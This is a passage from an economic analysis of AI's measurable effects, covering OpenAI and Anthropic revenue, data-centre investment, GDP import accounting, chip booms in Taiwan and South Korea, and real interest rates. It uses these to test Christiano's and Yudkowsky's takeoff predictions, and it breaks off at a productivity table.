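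If the economic value of what Americans produce had doubled in four years while measured growth stayed at 2.5% a year, the statistics would have missed gains worth about 90% of GDP, or some $26 trillion a year. That is more than 140 times the July 2026 estimate of what users gain from AI. People would notice that much extra housing, travel, medicine and entertainment, even if the official figures missed it.

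Rapid growth in what AI can do could more easily fail to show up in GDP. People might use AI mainly for things they already have in abundance, or rules and weak links might keep it out of most production. In either case, actual output would stay low along with measured output, so correcting GDP would not make this a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

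## AI revenue: how fast it has grown and how small it remains

AI companies' sales are easier to observe than AI's effect on output, and they have grown fast. OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest companies whose main business is selling AI models, took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than five times as much as a year earlier. Four quarters at that level would still be less than 0.1% of world output.

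### The record since 2023

AI companies usually publicize annualized revenue. OpenAI's was $1.6 billion in late 2023 (Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama*) and $3.4 billion by mid-2024 (Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*). OpenAI's finance chief later put the 2024 figure at $6 billion and said annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025 (LexisNexis, *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*). It topped $25 billion the following winter, according to The Information (Reuters, *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports*, 2026).

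Anthropic started much smaller, with annualized revenue of $87 million in January 2024, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). The company disclosed $47 billion in May 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Anthropic's other figures in the table come from Sacra, a private-company research firm.

| Date | OpenAI, annualized | Anthropic, annualized |
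|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2024 | $1.6 billion | $0.09 billion |
| Mid-2024 | $3.4 billion | No figure |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | No figure |
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | $9 billion |
| End of February 2026 | $25 billion | No figure |
| Late May 2026 | No figure | $47 billion |
| July (Anthropic) and August (OpenAI) 2026 | Over $40 billion | $65 billion |
| End of October (Anthropic) and November (OpenAI) 2026 | About $50 billion | $80 billion |

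Annualized revenue is an informal measure. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) explains that a company may take its sales for a quarter, a month or even a single day and extend them over a year. OpenAI would not tell *Fortune* how it calculates the figure. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes it as revenue from active subscriptions plus a projection of how much customers will use its products. When sales are rising, annualized revenue is well above what a company has earned. OpenAI finished 2025 at $21.4 billion annualized, but its revenue for the year was $13.1 billion.

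Actual revenue is firmer evidence, especially for Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before listing its shares in November 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives revenue for the latest quarters. The quarterly figures for 2025 can be worked out by subtraction from totals for longer periods in Sacra, Fortune (2026) and *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

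OpenAI is still private, so its quarterly figures come from people who have seen them. Its revenue rose nearly threefold in a year according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), or 2.6-fold according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

| Quarter | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic's growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
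| Q1 2025 | No figure | $0.37 billion | No figure |
| Q2 2025 | No figure | $0.79 billion | About 110% |
| Q3 2025 | $3.4–3.8 billion | $1.4 billion | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | No figure | $2.0 billion | 47% |
| Q1 2026 | No figure | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion | 47% |

### Why OpenAI's $70 billion became $50 billion

Anthropic and OpenAI report some sales through partners differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use an AI model, and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic reports $100 in revenue and a $20 expense, which is called gross reporting. On certain partner sales, OpenAI reports only its $80 share as revenue, which is called net reporting. Either way, the AI company keeps $80. US accounting rules allow gross reporting when the AI company is the principal in the sale, meaning it controls the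 customer relationship and is responsible for the product, and net reporting when it is only an agent.

In late September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. By OpenAI's own method, the figure was $50 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained in October that the higher number was an attempt to show investors what OpenAI's revenue would be if it counted partner sales as Anthropic does.

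The choice between gross and net reporting matters less for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a source familiar with the company's finances who said net reporting would lower its revenue by about 6–10%. Applying this to the latest figures gives Anthropic and OpenAI a combined annualized revenue of $122–125 billion if both report net, and about $150 billion if both report gross. Adding their publicized figures without adjustment gives $130 billion.

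### Revenue as a share of output

US output is roughly $32 trillion a year, and world output is roughly $125 trillion at market exchange rates. Third-quarter revenue of $27 billion equals $108 billion at an annual rate, or 0.34% of US output and 0.09% of world output. The more recent figure of $130 billion is about 0.4% of US output and 0.1% of world output.

These shares leave out Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese developers, whose AI sales are hard to separate from the rest of their business. Even if the true total were three times as large, it would be only about 0.3% of world output. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI developers now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's total sales.

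The increase in revenue matters more for growth than its level. The two companies' third-quarter sales were about $22 billion higher than a year earlier, or $88 billion at an annual rate. Even if all of that were new output, it would add only 0.07 percentage points to world growth. For world output to double in four years, annual growth would have to be about 15 percentage points higher than it is now.

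Much of the revenue is not new output, because AI companies buy so much from other firms. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and earned $13.1 billion in revenue. Close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers. Its sales minus its purchases from other firms may have been negative, although official statistics would give a higher value added because they count research and new software as investment. GDP also includes Microsoft's value added, so it still captures most of the activity.

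AI companies' sales to businesses also overlap with those businesses' own sales. GDP counts a $20 monthly chatbot subscription as consumer spending if a person buys it for use at home, but only as part of the price of legal services if a law firm buys it. About half of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses.

Revenue can also understate what users gain. By the survey estimate discussed earlier, AI was worth $183 billion a year to US users in July 2026, beyond what they paid for it. That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic were earning from all their customers worldwide. Falling prices widen the gap. Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* cites a price index showing that leading US models had become almost a quarter cheaper since mid-July. When prices fall by a quarter, usage must rise by a third to keep revenue level, so even fast growth in usage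 may not raise revenue.

### The slowdown during 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Sustained for a year, the first rate would multiply revenue by 36 and the second by 4.6. The quarterly increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, third-quarter growth would have been about 52%, so they explain little of the slowdown.

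One slow quarter is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, however. Anthropic's growth had also fallen to 47% at the end of 2025, and then it nearly tripled. Sacra's estimates are stronger evidence that the latest slowdown has lasted. They show annualized revenue rising 23% in about three months, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. At that rate, revenue would grow only 2.3-fold in a year.

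OpenAI's growth has been even less steady. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that annualized revenue rose more than 20% in July alone, a rate that would increase it ninefold in a year. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion by the end of September and was still there at the end of November, roughly 20% below what the company had expected. The *Wall Street Journal* report that gave these figures partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model. Forlini adds that Google's newest model was gaining market share, so OpenAI's revenue may have leveled off partly because customers moved to competitors. OpenAI said that it was growing rapidly and that annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

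OpenAI's next quarterly figure will probably look better than this. If annualized revenue stays at $50 billion throughout the fourth quarter, the company will take in $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third, entirely because of growth that happened before October.

### How long until 1% or 10% of world output?

If revenue starts at *R* and multiplies by *m* every year, it reaches a target *X* after

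*n* = ln(*X*/*R*) / ln(*m*)

years. For AI revenue to equal 1% of today's world output, it would have to reach $1.25 trillion. The table starts from $130 billion in November 2026.

| Growth in revenue | Years to 1% of world output | Years to 10% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 3.3 (early 2030) | 6.6 (mid-2033) |
| Tripling every year | 2.1 (late 2028) | 4.2 (start of 2031) |
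| Fivefold every year | 1.4 (spring 2028) | 2.8 (autumn 2029) |

The world economy will also grow, but nominal growth of 5% a year would delay the dates by at most about six months. The growth rate assumed for AI revenue matters much more. Over the year to the third quarter, combined revenue grew more than fivefold, which points to the last row. In the three months or so to the autumn, each company's annualized revenue rose by about 25%, which points to a rate only slightly above the first row's. Using the latest figure instead of the yearly one would make the 10% date more than two years later.

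Such fast growth cannot last long. Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold a year since January 2024. At that rate, it would exceed today's world output by early 2030. OpenAI's growth has already slowed, from more than threefold in both 2024 and 2025 to a little over twofold in the first eleven months of 2026.

Part of the reason is that a young company can grow just by finding new customers or taking them from competitors. Once most potential customers have signed up, it needs each of them to spend more to keep growing. Competition also tends to turn improvements in the technology into lower prices.

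Computing capacity also limits how fast AI revenue can grow. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, about as fast as its annualized revenue, which works out to roughly $10 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, AI revenue equal to 10% of world output would need about 1,200 gigawatts, or about a third of all the electricity the world now generates. More efficient chips and models would reduce that requirement, and companies could earn more per gigawatt from systems that did more valuable work. But they would still have to build a very large number of data centres, which takes years.

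### How earlier forecasts did

In 2021, Christiano expected revenue from AI coding tools to start below $10 million and double every year, reaching about $160 million in 2026. Annualized revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reached $1 billion in November 2025, according to InterCapital, and passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. That is about 16 times what Christiano forecast for all such tools in 2026, and a level he did not expect them to reach until 2030.

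The evidence is mixed on whether revenue rose smoothly. Claude Code went from general release to $2.5 billion in less than a year, but programmers were already paying for other AI coding tools, such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor. If total revenue from these tools rose from $10 million in 2021 to at least $2.5 billion in early 2026, it multiplied by about three and a half each year on average. Growth probably became much faster towards the end, since Claude Code's revenue alone grew 2.5-fold in about three months.

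Christiano's forecast was too low by more than a factor of ten, and he was probably wrong about the steady pace. Yudkowsky deserves little credit for anticipating the surge, because he had said that neither five years of stagnation nor a leap within two years would greatly surprise him. The higher revenue also favours Christiano's broader view that useful AI earns a great deal of money before the most powerful systems exist.

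Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement about total AI revenue concerned trillions of dollars. The current $130 billion would have to rise almost eightfold to reach $1 trillion, so it is still well below the level Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited." It has passed the $100 billion mark in a rough scoring method that Christiano suggested in 2023. By that method, someone who had given slow and fast takeoff equal odds should now put 75% on slow takeoff. The method favors the slow-takeoff side because it assumes that view was certain to predict this much revenue. The $100 billion mark also refers to annual revenue, and the two companies' actual sales over the past twelve months were still well below that. The modest-growth view predicted large AI revenue about as well as the slow-takeoff view did, so the result doesn't count against it.

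The companies' own forecasts have missed in both directions. Before its second quarter ended, Anthropic told investors to expect $10.9 billion in revenue for the quarter and annualized revenue above $50 billion by the end of July (The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026)). Actual revenue for the quarter was 6% higher than forecast, and Sacra's July estimate of annualized revenue is 30% above the $50 billion. OpenAI was too optimistic. In October it expected to reach $70 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year (Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*). If that forecast uses the same method as the $50 billion reported for November, annualized revenue would have to grow 40% in December to meet it.

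In February 2026, OpenAI issued a longer-term forecast of $280 billion in revenue in 2030 (The Daily Upside). Reaching it would require growth of about 85% a year from 2025, and the total would equal only about 0.2% of today's world output. OpenAI missed a two-month target by 20%, and Christiano's five-year forecast was too low by a factor of about 16, so revenue projections for the 2030s are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

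### What customers' spending can and cannot show

Customers are buying far more AI than they did a year ago, even though many could use free versions, partly because prices are low. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned in the third quarter, on an adjusted basis, so some of its customers might leave if they had to pay the full cost. But part of that spending went to developing future models rather than serving current users. Demand on this scale does not depend on selling at a loss, since Anthropic sold more than OpenAI in the same quarter with an adjusted operating margin of 15%, excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges.

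The same AI revenue can accompany very different changes in economic output. Suppose an insurance company pays $1 million for AI that saves it $3 million in wages. If it handles the same number of claims and the workers it lays off remain unemployed, the company is more profitable but the economy produces no more. If those workers find other jobs, or the company uses the savings to expand, output rises. The AI developer records $1 million of revenue either way. Even if AI revenue reached 10% of world output, most of it could be money that firms used to pay in wages.

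AI's small share of output does not prove that its effect is small either. Electricity accounts for only a few percent of spending in rich countries, but almost nothing would work without it. The share is more useful for estimating the effect of a further price cut. By the rule behind Acemoglu's estimate, if US firms spent 0.3% of GDP on AI and its price fell by a quarter, productivity would rise by less than 0.1%. But the rule cannot predict what will happen if firms reorganize their work around AI. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms were not using AI very intensively, if at all.

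## Investment, chip supply and financial markets

American companies are investing about eight times as much in data centres as OpenAI and Anthropic take in from customers. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman puts this investment, including the computers and communications equipment inside the buildings, at about 2.5% of US GDP, or $840 billion a year. It is the most visible effect AI has had on the economy so far. But much of the money goes to factories in Asia, and economists disagree about how much it has added to US growth.

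### The size of the build-out

Companies were building data centres long before chatbots, so AI does not account for all of the $840 billion. Furman compares the spending with its 2015 to 2022 trend and finds that it began to exceed the trend in mid-2024. By the third quarter of 2026, the excess had reached 1.3% of GDP, about half of the total.

Technology companies' capital spending has grown quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts spending by large technology companies at $245 billion in 2024. The investment firm Apollo expected the biggest cloud companies to spend about $646 billion in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). These totals are only a rough guide to AI investment. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), reports that servers and networking made up only about a third of Amazon's property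 and equipment at the end of 2025, because the company also owns many warehouses. The totals also increasingly leave out data centres that companies lease.

Furman cites an estimate that the AI build-out will eventually exceed the railway and telecommunications booms. It has already passed the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, but relative to the economy it is still smaller than Britain's railway boom, which took up about 7% of national income in 1847. Neither earlier boom brought output close to doubling in four years, so a build-out of 2.5% of GDP is about as likely under the modest-growth view as under the slow-takeoff view.

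Meanwhile, US private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, factory construction fell 22%, and office and warehouse construction each fell 13%. Some of this would have happened without AI. Knightley, in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, notes that other technology construction fell after a government programme to subsidize chip factories ran its course. But the pattern fits Christiano's expectation that AI's early growth would displace other activity.

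### Why estimates of its contribution to growth differ

In September 2025, Furman calculated that US GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of that year without investment in data centres and information technology (Fortune, 2025). This calculation removes technology investment from the growth figures but leaves everything else unchanged, including the imports that the investment required. In a 2026 simulation, he instead estimated how large the economy would have been if companies had never started building, and found that the whole build-out since mid-2024 had raised GDP by about 0.3%.

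Imports matter because of how statisticians add up GDP:

GDP = *C* + *I* + *G* + *X* − *M*

where *C* is consumer spending, *I* is investment, *G* is government spending, *X* is exports and *M* is imports. If a US company buys a $3 million rack of servers from a Taiwanese factory, *I* rises by $3 million, *M* rises by $3 million and US GDP does not change. The purchase still counts as an enormous amount of investment in any estimate that ignores *M*.

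Subtracting imports removed most of AI's measured contribution to growth in the last quarter of 2025. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the Federal Reserve note's figures. Spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computing equipment added about 0.75 percentage points to annualized growth, but net imports of computers and their parts subtracted 0.61 points, leaving 0.14. The whole economy grew at a rate of only 0.2% that quarter, so AI's contribution was nearly four times total growth before subtracting imports and about 70% of it afterwards. These shares are misleading because total growth was so close to zero.

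In the next quarter, the spending added 1.18 points and imports subtracted 0.45, leaving 0.73 points, or about a third of growth. Timing may explain part of the difference between the two quarters, because a server that arrives in December and goes into a data centre in January lowers the estimate for the earlier quarter and raises it for the later one. The estimate averages 0.44 points over the two quarters.

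*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Patro and Rubinton, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, estimated how much AI investment contributed to GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025. *Signal Briefing / SB-2026-009* (2026) gives the study's result as 0.97 percentage points before subtracting imports, compared with 0.81 points from similar investment in 2000, at the end of the dot-com boom. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy subtracted technology imports and got 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points for the same three quarters.

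| Estimate | Period | Before imports, points a year | After imports, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patro and Rubinton | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.97 | No figure |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | No average | 0.4 |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 | 0.73 |
| Furman, build-out alone | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | No figure | 0.13 |
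| Furman, with the stock-market boom | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | No figure | 0.27 |

Economists also disagree about which spending to count, because the national accounts have no category for AI. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculated technology investment's share of growth in three ways for the year to the second quarter of 2026. The share was 50% when he counted all information-processing equipment, software and data centres, a broad category that includes photocopiers and medical instruments. It fell to 44% when he counted only computers, related equipment and software, and to 36% when he then subtracted net imports. He thinks the true share is about a third. Even the narrow definition includes office computers and much software unrelated to AI.

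Statistics could also understate the contribution. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official figures may count some AI servers as supplies that companies use up rather than as long-lived equipment. When a US company designs a chip that a foreign factory makes, the accounts may also not count all of the American income from the design as exports.

### Furman's simulation

Furman used a model of the US economy that Federal Reserve staff have relied on since 1996. He assumed that 75% of the spending above trend went on imports, with import shares of about 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction. That spending was 1.3% of GDP, so the domestic quarter was 0.33%, close to the simulated total effect of 0.3%. The knock-on effects must therefore roughly cancel out. Construction workers spend their wages, but in the model the Federal Reserve responds to the stronger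 economy by raising interest rates, which discourages home building.

The simulation gives lower numbers than the Federal Reserve note mainly because it leaves out software, counts only spending above the earlier trend and allows for the rise in interest rates. It also excludes any productivity gain from AI. Furman calls it one model rather than the definitive truth, and says the import share could be higher than he assumed.

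Rising share prices have added as much to GDP as the construction has. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's release, and their value has more than tripled. People who own shares spend some of their gains, and when Furman adds this spending to the simulation, the effect on GDP doubles to 0.6%. Knightley gets a similar result with a simpler calculation. Households' financial assets have grown from $109 trillion to $142 trillion since late 2022, and he assumes that they spend 1.5 cents of each additional dollar. That comes to 0.44% of GDP, but he attributes the entire rise in wealth to AI, which probably overstates its effect.

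If the AI build-out stopped and AI shares lost their gains, growth in the model would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. If the build-out kept growing by 0.5% of GDP a year, it would raise GDP by about 0.7% by the end of 2028. Both effects are tiny compared with the growth needed for output to double in four years.

### The strong third quarter of 2026

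US growth then rose from 2.2% annualized in the second quarter to 4.3% in the third. The first official estimate for the third quarter, in the BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), was 3.4%, which the agency revised upward in late November. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending and to stronger business investment, which the AI build-out and software had increased.

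The first estimate of US growth already showed investment in computers and related equipment growing at an annual rate of 37.4% and software at 9.6% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3%. In the revised figures, consumer spending grew 4.2%, and net exports took 3.21 percentage points off growth (牛, 2026, *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*). Imports accounted for about 2.6 of those points. Rainey attributes the surge in imports to AI equipment such as chips, though not all the imports were for data centres.

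Over the four quarters to September 2026, annualized growth averaged about 2.2%, so the strong quarter mostly made up for a very weak one at the end of 2025. If growth continued at 4.3%, output would double in a little over 16 years.

### Why the test needs world figures

The four-year doubling test uses world output, in which exports (*X*) and imports (*M*) cancel out because one country's imports are another's exports. The $3 million rack adds nothing to US GDP, but it adds $3 million to Taiwan's exports and therefore to world output, minus the value of whatever the factory would otherwise have made.

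For the world as a whole, the relevant figures are the larger ones, which do not subtract imports. Spending above trend in the United States is about $430 billion a year, or 0.35% of world output. It built up over roughly two and a quarter years, adding about 0.15 percentage points a year to world growth. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that about half of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States. If the rest of the world has increased its spending by as much, the total is 0.3 points a year. This is probably too high, because some of the money would otherwise have gone into houses and factories.

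The effect is much easier to see in the countries that make the hardware. Taiwan's economy grew 13.72% in the first half of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's economy grows 13.72% in H1, strongest in 50 years*, 2026). In November the government's statistics agency raised its full-year forecast from 11.05% to 13.28% (News.at, *Taiwans Wirtschaft wächst durch KI-Boom um über 13 Prozent*, 2026). South Korea's central bank expects growth of 3.9% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027 (Xinhua, *S. Korea's central bank raises 2027 growth forecast to 4.1 pct*, 2026).

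Taiwan's and South Korea's economies are small relative to the world's. Taiwan's GDP per person is forecast at $46,767, according to 台灣大紀元's *半世紀最強全年經濟成長飆13.28%* (2026), which works out to around $1.1 trillion a year for about 23 million people. South Korea produces roughly $2 trillion. The last column of the table counts only growth above 3% for Taiwan and 2% for South Korea, the rates assumed for an ordinary year.

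| Country | Share of world output | Growth in 2026 (forecast) | Contribution to world growth | Part above an ordinary year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.9% | 13.3% | 0.12 points | 0.09 points |
| South Korea | 1.6% | 3.9% | 0.06 points | 0.03 points |
| Together | 2.5% | | 0.18 points | 0.12 points |

The boom in Taiwan and South Korea has raised world growth by about a tenth of a percentage point. Adding this to the estimate from investment would count much of the same spending twice, because American companies buy most of the chips that the two countries sell.

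Taiwan's economy is forecast to grow 13.3% in 2026, a rate that would double output in five and a half years if it continued. The IMF classes Taiwan as an advanced economy, and Moll and Imas consider 10% growth extremely unlikely in such economies. But Taiwan is growing this fast by selling chips to much larger economies, which the world as a whole cannot do. The statistics agency expects growth to fall to 6.51% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026).

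In South Korea, much of the boom consists of higher prices. The industry that makes computers, electronics and optical equipment, including chips, produced an average of 7.5% of the country's GDP at current prices from 2022 to 2025 and 20.7% in the first half of 2026 (이 (2026), in *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체' [종합]*). If the rest of the economy had stayed the same size, the value of the industry's output would have had to triple to reach that share. If the volume of its output had tripled, real GDP would have risen by about 17%, several times the central bank's growth forecast, so most of the increase must be in prices. Higher chip prices transfer income to South Korea from its customers but don't add to world output.

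### Spending on AI and output from AI

Building a data centre is spending on AI, while the work its AI systems later do, such as handling insurance claims or designing a drug, is output.

Carpinelli and colleagues argue that sales of computing could soon match investment in it. A rack of Nvidia's chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the land, building and power supply, and about $0.2 million a year to run. Cloud companies quote rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for one, so a rack that is always in use would pay for itself in about a year.

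So far they have not. The three largest public clouds had combined revenue of about $350 billion in the year to September 2025, probably mostly from conventional services, and the two leading AI developers now have combined sales of about $108 billion a year. Large customers negotiate discounts from the quoted rents, and many data centres are still under construction. Part of the revenue also comes from AI companies that rent computing to train their next models, so only the AI industry uses that output.

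Christiano's predictions cover both kinds of activity, but a four-year doubling depends on output from AI. Spending can raise total output only while there are idle workers and machines, and Furman notes that the US economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment. At full employment, building more data centres mostly means building less of other things. Investment makes up roughly a quarter of world output. Even if all of it went into data centres, world output would hardly change until they began to produce something or help people produce more.

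Heavy investment is evidence about the future because it shows that companies expect large sales. However, in Epoch AI's GATE model, the optimal investment for 2025 was about thirty times the current US build-out.

### How Christiano's predictions have done

The investment predictions from 2021 have done well, as long as one leaves out Nvidia.

| Signature | What Christiano expected before the most powerful systems | Position in late 2026 |
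|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI and its hardware | Trillions of dollars | $840 billion a year on US data centres; over $1 trillion in total since 2024 |
| Input prices | Buyers bid them up | Memory chips have become much more expensive |
| Chip-making | A massive expansion | Growth of 13% in Taiwan; new factories in South Korea |
| Valuations | Speculative rises that finance investment worth a significant share of world output | Values of leading companies have more than tripled; the US build-out is 0.7% of world output |
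| Nvidia | Loses its high markup and trails other AI-related shares | The reverse |

Total investment since 2024 has passed $1 trillion, and worldwide investment in a single year may have too. Yudkowsky's model nearly ruled out investment on this scale, so this is the clearest success for the slow-takeoff side so far. But it is limited evidence, because he soon qualified that prediction and a large investment boom also fits the modest-growth view.

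Capital spending by the largest technology companies has grown about two and a half times in two years. This growth is fast, but far less abrupt than the jump in spending that Christiano said would move him towards Yudkowsky's view.

The prediction about input prices was right for memory but not for computing power as a whole. Soto and colleagues find that the cost of leading AI chips per unit of computing power has fallen steeply. Memory, however, has become scarce. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70% of the world's main type of memory chip. EconoTimes' *Bank of Korea raises growth forecast for 2027 to 4.1%* (2026) reports that South Korea's exports in October 2026 were worth 93.7% more than a year earlier, and that the central bank expects chip prices, profits and export volumes to stay high in 2027. The bank also expects manufacturers to build more chip factories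 and expand capacity for high-bandwidth memory, the kind that AI chips need. If supply catches up with demand, the memory boom could end even while AI keeps improving.

Higher valuations have made AI investment easier to finance, but nobody can say how much of the rise is speculative until the expected profits either arrive or don't. AI investment is a large share of US business spending but still under 1% of world output, which is probably less than Christiano meant by a "significant share".

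Christiano's forecast about Nvidia was wrong. The company's gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of its products, rose from about 65% in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to 75% three years later. Between the 2021 exchange and the end of 2025, its share price rose roughly eightfold, far more than the share prices of Google or TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the hardware industry as a set of oligopolies, in which a few companies earn high profits protected by barriers to entry. This suggests that Christiano overestimated how quickly competition works in the AI industry.

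### What interest rates should do if people expect explosive growth

Long-term interest rates are a better guide to investors' expectations for the whole economy than share prices, which reflect what investors expect particular companies to earn. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used these rates to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI within the next thirty years.

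People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many people think this way, lenders become scarce and borrowers numerous, so the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, has to rise. The standard formula is

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, and *ρ* measures impatience, the preference for having things sooner. The last term, *θ*, measures how quickly an additional dollar loses value as people get richer. If *θ* is 1, someone with twice the income values another dollar half as much.

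Suppose *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1. With expected growth of 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. With the 19% annual growth needed for a four-year doubling, the interest rate is 20%, or 39% if *θ* is 2.

These rates apply while the fast growth is under way. The yield on a long-term bond averages rates over the bond's whole life, and it also reflects how likely investors think fast growth is. The next table uses the same values, with *θ* at 1, and assumes one four-year doubling during the bond's life and 2% growth in all other years.

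| Chance that investors give to a four-year doubling | Real yield on a ten-year bond | Real yield on a thirty-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Certain | 9.1% | 5.0% |

The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields are real interest rates. In 2025 the ten-year bonds yielded about 2% and the thirty-year bonds about 2.5%. Both yields had been negative in 2021, but most of the increase came during 2022, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation and before ChatGPT was released. The ten-year yield would have had to rise another seven percentage points to match the bottom row. That would have made most mortgages and business loans unaffordable, and yields did not rise by nearly that much in 2026.

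Short-term rates are low even where AI has changed the economy most. South Korea's central bank raised its main rate to 3.25% in November 2026 (Lee, 2026, *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%*). The bank expects 2.4% inflation in 2027, which leaves a real rate below 1%. A central bank sets this rate mainly to control inflation, so the rate is weaker evidence than a long-term yield.

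Investors as a group clearly do not think a four-year doubling in the next decade is likely. It is much harder to tell whether they give it a 20% chance, because that belief would raise the ten-year yield by only about one percentage point, and government borrowing, inflation or an ageing population could easily move it as much. The build-out itself also pushes rates up by adding to the demand for money and labour, so even a clear rise would not prove that people expected to become rich.

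The formula also treats everybody as one average person. People who expect AI to take their jobs, or who think owning shares will soon be the only way to earn an income, have good reason to save more. Knightley reports that the richest fifth of American households hold 72% of the country's wealth. If most of the gains go to people who already have more than they can easily spend, everyone else may keep saving and hold interest rates down. New products could also hold rates down, because people have more reason to save if there will be better things to buy later, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life.

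Investors may also be wrong. Someone sure that explosive growth is coming could profit by borrowing at today's long-term rates or betting that bond prices will fall. But the bet might take ten years to pay off, and few people have enough money to move a market worth tens of trillions of dollars. Bond investors' record on AI is hard to assess because almost none of their past forecasts depended on it.

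High share prices are consistent with low interest rates. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but it also raises interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today. When *θ* is 1, the two effects cancel for the market as a whole. When *θ* is higher, faster expected growth lowers share prices relative to current profits. Because the boom is concentrated in seven companies, investors seem to be betting on who will earn the profits from AI more than forecasting that everyone will soon be much richer.

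Low yields fit the modest-growth view best. They count against the slow-takeoff view only to the extent that investors can see several years ahead. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can dismiss them entirely, because on that view the market would have no more warning than anyone else. But investors who expected a catastrophe would also have little reason to save, which would raise yields, so low yields show that few investors expect one soon.

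## Productivity and labour's share of income

If the AI in the new data centres helps people produce more or does work in their place, output per hour should rise faster than usual. So far it is growing at an ordinary pace in the US. It rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Meanwhile, workers' share of US income has fallen to a record low.

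### The productivity record

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| 1995–2004 | About 2.8% |
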